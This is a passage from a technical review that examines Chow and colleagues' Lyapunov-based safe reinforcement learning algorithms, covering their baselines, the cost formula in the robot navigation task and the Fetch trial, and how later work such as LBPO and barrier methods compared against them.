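In the introduction to both versions, Chow and colleagues say they compare their algorithms with CPO. But the algorithm they call CPO in the experiments is their own SPPO, which uses PPO instead of trust-region policy optimization and has no line search. They disclose this and give three reasons. Leaving out the line search saves computation while keeping the performance of PPO. It also lets them train a version of CPO end to end. And they consider that version a fairer baseline for their other algorithms, which can also be trained end to end.

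The PPO plots show PPO, PPO with the Lagrangian method, SPPO and SPPO-a. They have no separate curve for CPO, although the appendix lists CPO separately among the algorithms in the grid search. Chow and colleagues include SPPO among their own algorithms when they write that these stay below the limit, but they also use it as the CPO baseline when they write that a-projection learns more effectively than CPO.

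The comparison between SPPO and SPPO-a is still useful because both build on PPO. It suggests that correcting actions works better than constraining the average effect of a parameter update. The captions in the CoRL version also suggest this, since Chow and colleagues describe only SPPO-a as stable and safe for the PPO plots, but describe both projections that way for the main DDPG plots. Even this comparison is uncertain if the SPPO code included the action correction that appears in its pseudo-code.

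The comparison with SPPO is weak evidence about the original CPO, because SPPO omits the line search, which is one of CPO's safety mechanisms. CPO might have rejected an unsafe update that SPPO made.

Achiam and colleagues' results give some reason to expect more from CPO. On their versions of Point-Circle and Point-Gather, CPO kept the constraint cost almost exactly at limits of 5 and 0.1, both stricter than the limits here. The reward curves aren't directly comparable because the tasks and networks differ.

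The reasons for the substitution are also weaker than they look. Saving computation matters to someone choosing an algorithm, but it doesn't justify leaving the leading competitor out of a simulation study. Making the baseline trainable end to end removes one of the differences that are supposed to favor the new method, so the experiments can't show how much that difference helps. In the conclusion, Chow and colleagues nevertheless say their results indicate better data efficiency than "competitors such as CPO". To show that, they needed to run the original algorithm, with its line search, on the same tasks.

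### Navigation in a simulated office

The navigation task is closer to the use Chow and colleagues have in mind. A wheeled robot has to reach a goal it cannot see, in a building it has no map of, without hitting things hard. The policy network receives 68 numbers. A laser scanner (lidar) provides 64 of them, which are distances to the nearest obstacle, measured up to 5 meters away across a 220-degree field of view. The other four give the goal's position relative to the robot and how fast that position is changing. Five times a second, the network sets the robot's forward and turning speeds. The simulator adds random noise to the sensor readings and actions.

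The task cost at each step is the squared distance to the goal, and the robot succeeds if it gets within 30 centimeters. The constraint limits what Chow and colleagues call the total impact energy of collisions. They limited the total rather than the speed at every step so that the robot could brush lightly against a wall but not ram anything.

The printed formula only partly accounts for impact energy. It gives each step near an obstacle a cost proportional to the robot's speed, but the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. Ten steps of contact at 0.1 meters per second therefore have the same total cost as one at 1 meter per second, although the single hard impact has a hundred times the energy of each light one. If the formula used squared speed, the hard impact would have ten times the cost of all the light ones together.

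Chow and colleagues trained the robot on a map of 22 by 18 meters, with goals 5 to 10 meters away. They compared DDPG, its Lagrangian version, SDDPG and SDDPG-a, but not CPO or its stand-in. An episode counted as a success if the robot reached the goal before it used up its collision allowance. The two Lyapunov methods had the highest success rates. Unconstrained DDPG often got closer to the goal but used up the allowance more often, and the Lagrangian method's results varied more. In one plotted example, the Lagrangian robot zigzags while the SDDPG-a robot takes a safer route.

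Chow et al. then tested the trained policies on a map of 60 by 47 meters, about seven times the area of the training map, with goals up to 15 meters away. Every method succeeded less often as the distance grew. The Lyapunov methods still succeeded more often than the other two and kept their constraint costs lower.

However, every method finished training with an average constraint cost above the limit, d0 = 100. So in the most realistic of the learning experiments, the Lyapunov methods did not satisfy the constraint they were designed to satisfy. The higher success rates are compatible with this, since a few episodes with heavy collisions can push the average over the limit even if most episodes stay under it.

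Chow and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation error, randomness in the task and a limit that may have been too strict. The noise and the restricted view of the surroundings make this problem harder than the MuJoCo tasks, where the physics is deterministic. But if the limit was too strict for any policy to meet, the method never had the safe baseline that its theory requires. In that case, the experiment shows only which algorithm broke the limit least, not whether the method stays safe when it starts from a safe policy. A second run with a looser limit would have helped distinguish these explanations, but they report none.

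### A limit that does not fit the formula

The limit of 100 is hard to interpret. In the appendix, the constraint cost of a step is the robot's speed divided by the episode length, T = 100, if the robot is touching or almost touching an obstacle, and zero otherwise. Costs aren't discounted, so the total for an episode is the robot's average speed, with steps away from obstacles counted as zero, and can't exceed its top speed. The robot in the later trial has a top speed of 7 kilometers per hour, or about 1.9 meters per second. If it scraped along a wall at full speed for the whole episode, its cost under the printed formula would be about 1.9, far below the limit of 100 that every method supposedly exceeded.

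Dropping the division by T doesn't solve the problem. The largest possible total would then be about 190, and a limit of 100 would not be too strict, since it would allow contact at full speed for half of every episode. The plots must use other units or another formula. If the unit were the joule, 100 would be the energy of a 150-kilogram robot moving at about 4 kilometers per hour, which would be a sensible limit for a collision, but Chow and colleagues don't say that it is. Without the unit, readers can compare the methods but can't tell how dangerous any of them was.

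### The trial on the Fetch robot

Finally, Chow and colleagues tested the SDDPG-a policy on a Fetch, a commercial wheeled robot whose weight they list as 150 kilograms. It drove through an ordinary office, along narrow corridors and around people walking by, and carried out 12 navigation tasks five times each. They report a total distance of 500 meters and an average distance to the goal of about 10 meters. These figures are presumably rounded, since 60 runs of 10 meters would total 600.

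The robot avoided both fixed obstacles and people who came into its path. Unlike in simulation, it wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. Several times it found no clear path and stopped instead of squeezing past an obstacle, which Chow and colleagues call the safety behavior they wanted.

The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation can work on a heavy machine among people, which is more than many reinforcement learning papers attempt. But the paper tests no other algorithm on the robot, so we can't tell whether the constraint caused the cautious stops or whether plain DDPG would have stopped too. It also doesn't report the number of collisions or the success rate. Even if none of the 60 runs had a collision, a true rate of one in twenty would be hard to rule out, since at that rate all 60 runs would be free of collisions about 5% of the time.

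The trial also doesn't test safety during learning, because the robot ran a finished policy. Chow and colleagues argue that such safety is critical in this application because engineers run partly trained policies on the robot to collect more data.

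## How later safe reinforcement learning received the method

In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) kept the method's Lyapunov constraint but enforced it with a penalty instead of a projection. They compared the resulting algorithm, LBPO, with CPO, with a Lagrangian version of PPO, and with their own re-implementation of SDDPG-a.

### A penalty in place of a projection

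For a deterministic policy, the Lyapunov constraint lets the new action add at most ε̃ to the baseline's expected future constraint cost. LBPO adds a term to the training objective in each state:

ψ(x) = −β log( ε̃ − [ Q_D(x, π(x)) − Q_D(x, πB(x)) ] ).

The term in square brackets is the added cost. As this cost approaches the budget ε̃, the penalty grows without limit, so optimization researchers call this kind of penalty a barrier. A larger β makes the agent more cautious.

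In practice, LBPO uses only the slope of this objective at the baseline, where the added cost is zero. The slope of ψ there is β/ε̃ times the slope of Q_D, so LBPO takes the same step as a Lagrangian method with λ = β/ε̃. With β = 0.005, the value Sikchi and colleagues used on most tasks, and the budget of 0.04 from the earlier example, λ is 0.125. If the slack falls from 4 to 0.4, the budget falls to 0.004 and λ rises to 1.25. A line search then shortens the step until it satisfies the Lyapunov constraint and a limit on the KL divergence.

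In θ-projection, λ is zero unless the step would break the linearized constraint, and the safety layer changes an action only if it would break the constraint. Policies can therefore reach the constraint limit, where a small critic error is enough to make them exceed it. LBPO, by contrast, pushes the policy away from risk at every step, and more strongly as the slack shrinks.

Sikchi and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which a point moves on a plane for ten steps. The reward and the constraint cost both equal the distance from the start, so the agent always gains by going up to the limit. When the critics had fewer samples to learn from, violations rose quickly for CPO and SDDPG-a, but less for LBPO. The comparison doesn't include Chow's own remedy for critic error, which tightens the limit by a safety margin and would also keep policies away from the original limit.

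The logarithm in LBPO is undefined when the baseline exceeds the limit, because ε̃ is then negative. The published algorithm has no separate step for this case, although some LBPO policies did exceed the limit.

### How often SDDPG-a broke the limit

The main tests used 12 tasks from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated environments for research on safe exploration. A point robot, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo" each had to reach a series of goals or push a box to them, at two levels of difficulty, among hazards, vases and pillars. The limit on total cost was 25 per 1,000-step episode. Sikchi and colleagues trained each method for 20 million steps with three random seeds, and recorded the share of policies during training that exceeded the limit. They started all the safety methods from the same policy, which they had already trained to minimize the constraint cost.

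They also added a simple baseline, BACKTRACK, which trains only on reward while the latest policy is safe and only on the constraint cost when that policy is over the limit.

On the four Doggo tasks, no safety method earned more than about 8% of the reward of unconstrained PPO. SDDPG-a, CPO and LBPO had no unsafe policies there, but this means little for robots that had hardly learned the task. Averages over the other eight tasks are more informative (negative rewards count as zero):

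| Method | Unsafe policies during training | Final reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
| SDDPG-a | 49% | 30% |
| BACKTRACK | 68% | 45% |
| LBPO | 6% | 38% |

SDDPG-a was over the limit about half the time, whereas in Chow's plots the cost soon settles below the threshold. Its violation rate ranged from 12% on the easier point-pushing task to 98% on the harder point-goal task. The 98% isn't a fair test of the theory, because the method needs a safe baseline policy, and Sikchi and colleagues could not find one for that task even by training on the constraint cost alone.

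Some of the violations may also be due to the re-implementation, which Sikchi and colleagues wrote without access to the original code. They trained a new network to imitate the corrected policy after every update, to avoid storing every earlier network. They report that imitation errors led to frequent violations. This imitation step comes from the 2018 algorithms and is not in the 2019 pseudo-code.

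### The role of recovery steps

Sikchi and colleagues suspected that the recovery step (Chow's safeguard update), rather than the constrained update, kept both CPO and SDDPG-a near the limit. They tested this with BACKTRACK, which uses only the recovery step. They found that BACKTRACK was competitive with both algorithms and concluded that the recovery step is enough to explain how well CPO and SDDPG-a perform.

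The results support only a weaker conclusion for SDDPG-a. It had fewer unsafe policies than BACKTRACK on eight of the 12 tasks, more on two and the same number on two. On the harder car-pushing task, 23% of its policies were unsafe, compared with 79% of BACKTRACK's. The projection therefore seems to have prevented some violations but lowered reward, since SDDPG-a earned less than BACKTRACK on six of the eight point and car tasks.

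Sikchi and colleagues also counted recovery steps over the first 400 updates and found that CPO and SDDPG-a often took about as many as BACKTRACK. The count adds little because a policy that exceeds the limit triggers a recovery step, so it is largely another measure of violations.

It still matters how much of the safety in the 2019 plots came from the Lyapunov constraint. Running Chow et al.'s algorithms with and without the safeguard would show this.

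### The Lagrangian method in later tests

Chow and colleagues wrote that the Lagrangian method may not suit problems in which safety during training is crucial. The Safety Gym results support this, because on every task at least 34% of the Lagrangian agent's policies were unsafe. But the results don't show that SDDPG-a is a clear improvement. It had fewer unsafe policies than the Lagrangian agent on nine of the 12 tasks, including all four Doggo tasks. On the other eight, it had fewer on five and more on three, and on one of those five the difference was only 54% to 56%. Averaged over those eight tasks, the Lagrangian agent earned over 50% more reward with a similar rate of violations.

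Some of the Lagrangian method's problems come from how it adjusts λ. The usual rule adds a multiple of the latest violation to λ at each update, so λ is a running total of past violations. λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, and by then it may be too high. The cost then drops well below the limit, λ falls too far, and the cycle repeats.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) attributes the method's heavy use of data to such oscillation and reports that PID control helps. A PID controller responds to the current error and its rate of change as well as its running total, so it can start to lower λ before the cost reaches the limit. Chow and colleagues adjusted λ by ordinary gradient steps, so their experiments don't show how their algorithms compare with a PID-controlled version of the method.

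Sikchi and colleagues found that their CPO results differed significantly from those in the original Safety Gym benchmark, which they attribute to starting CPO from a safe policy. A ranking of CPO and Lagrangian agents that start from untrained networks may therefore not hold for agents that start from a safe policy. The benefit of PID control and the effect of the starting policy on CPO concern methods that compete with Chow's. Only the SDDPG-a runs test one of Chow's own algorithms, and they don't cover SDDPG, SPPO or SPPO-a.

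### A limit on the average

All of these methods limit an expected total cost. Kushwaha and Biron contrast this with a hard limit at every time step and with a chance constraint, which requires a whole run to stay safe with at least a given probability. A limit on the average permits some runs to be as bad as the task allows. Suppose the limit is 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If a robot does no harm in nine runs out of ten but incurs a cost of 1 at every step of the tenth, its average cost is 10 and it counts as safe.

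The limit d0 on expected cost restricts how common bad runs can be. By Markov's inequality, the share of runs with a cost of c or more is at most d0/c, so with d0 = 10, at most one run in five can have a cost of 50 or more. But guaranteeing in this way that a disaster with a cost of 100 happens in no more than one run in a thousand would require d0 = 0.1. The robot could then hardly touch anything, because minor contact would be enough to reach the limit.

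Chow and colleagues justify the cumulative limit in the navigation task by saying that it allows a light brush against a wall but not a hard collision. This is a good reason not to forbid all contact, but it doesn't answer the objection about averages, because many clean runs can still offset one hard collision. They also call such a limit "required", which is too strong, since a cap on collision speed would also allow a light brush and forbid ramming.

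Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, aim for no violations. Near the edge of the safe region, their algorithm overrides the policy's action with a correction computed from the system's motion an instant earlier. In a simulation of a turning vehicle, it had no violations during training, whereas CPO was sometimes unsafe. They did not test Chow's algorithms, though these limit the same kind of average as CPO.

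The stronger guarantee additionally requires the designer to know in which directions the controls push the system, and roughly how strongly. The theory also assumes the system has no random noise, so it would not cover Chow's noisy navigation task.

### From average cost to the probability of failure

Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, used Chow's 2018 method but counted only the first entry into an unsafe region as a cost, so that the limit on expected cost caps the probability of failure. Their threshold of α = 0.2 lets at most one run in five fail. The constraint treats all failures as equally bad.

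Huh and Yang wanted to map the states from which an agent can stay safe with probability at least 1 − α. At each iteration, they build a Lyapunov function from the current policy, then choose the safest policy the function allows. The per-step budget is again the slack divided by the expected length of a run, but they use the smallest value over all the starting states they need to protect. If the estimates are exact, the new policy is safe from every state in the current safe set, so the set never shrinks.

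A cautious policy rarely visits the edge of the safe set, where new data would be most useful. Huh and Yang therefore explore with a second policy, trained to take as much risk as the Lyapunov constraint permits. They first tested this on a simple simulated system with a position, a velocity and a grid of states. With the second policy, the agent correctly identified 44% of the truly safe states on average, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning.

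They needed neural networks for a simulated robot arm and, like Chow and colleagues in 2019, had to handle a separate constraint for each of infinitely many states. They used the Lagrangian method, with a network that outputs a different λ for each state. A single λ for the worst state would have kept rising, because approximation errors make it likely that some state appears to violate the constraint. Their version therefore reintroduces the learned multiplier that Chow's projections avoid.

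On the robot arm, the agent with the exploring policy wrongly labeled 4.1% of states as safe, compared with 7.3% for the baseline without the Lyapunov method. But to save computation, Huh and Yang set λ to zero for the main policy in this version, so the constraint applied only to the exploring policy. In the version without an exploring policy, they found that constraining the main policy degraded overall performance. The improvement therefore seems to come from better exploration and not from constraining the policy that defines the safe set.

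### Where the method stands in the field

Kushwaha and Biron, whose review now extends to 2026, place the 2019 paper both among methods that use a Lyapunov function to define the safe policies of a CMDP and among methods that project actions or parameters. They list weaknesses including the need for a safe starting policy, constraints that may leave no allowed action, excessive caution and biased gradients.

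The safety layer illustrates the gradient problem. When the layer is active, it outputs a = πθ − λ*g, which doesn't change if the network's proposal πθ moves along g. If the gradient flows through the layer, the network gets no signal to stop proposing actions that are too risky in that direction. If training instead treats the proposal as the action taken, it credits the proposal with the results of the layer's corrected action.

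Kushwaha and Biron also write that projection methods "can enforce hard safety at execution time". This is misleading for Chow's algorithms, because their safety layer limits only an expected future cost. Kushwaha and Biron find that most methods with a model of the system offer strict guarantees, while model-free methods offer probabilistic or confidence bounds. Chow et al. say their algorithms, which are model-free, have no provable guarantee.

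Many methods now change an unsafe action as little as possible, but they usually use a different constraint from Chow's. Control engineers use a control barrier function, a function of the state that marks the boundary of the safe region, and correct any action that would take the system across it. Kushwaha and Biron call this a dominant template in barrier-based safe reinforcement learning and cite nine papers that use it. Like Chow's safety layer, this method finds the correction by solving a small quadratic program. It can enforce a hard limit as long as some allowed action exists, but it needs a known or learned model of how actions change the state.

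Projection is less prominent in recent work that uses Lyapunov functions. Kushwaha and Biron list six such papers from 2025 and describe none of them as a projection method. Most of the methods build the Lyapunov function into the reward, the critic or the training loss.

They also warn that researchers generally can't compare published results across these families, because the tasks, constraints and measures differ too much. They recommend Safe-Control-Gym, a set of cart-pole and quadrotor simulations, as a common benchmark. It has the advantage of supplying the equations of motion that barrier methods need. Chow's algorithms could run there without the equations, since they learn from recorded runs alone, so the benchmark would be suitable for measuring how much knowing the equations improves safety.
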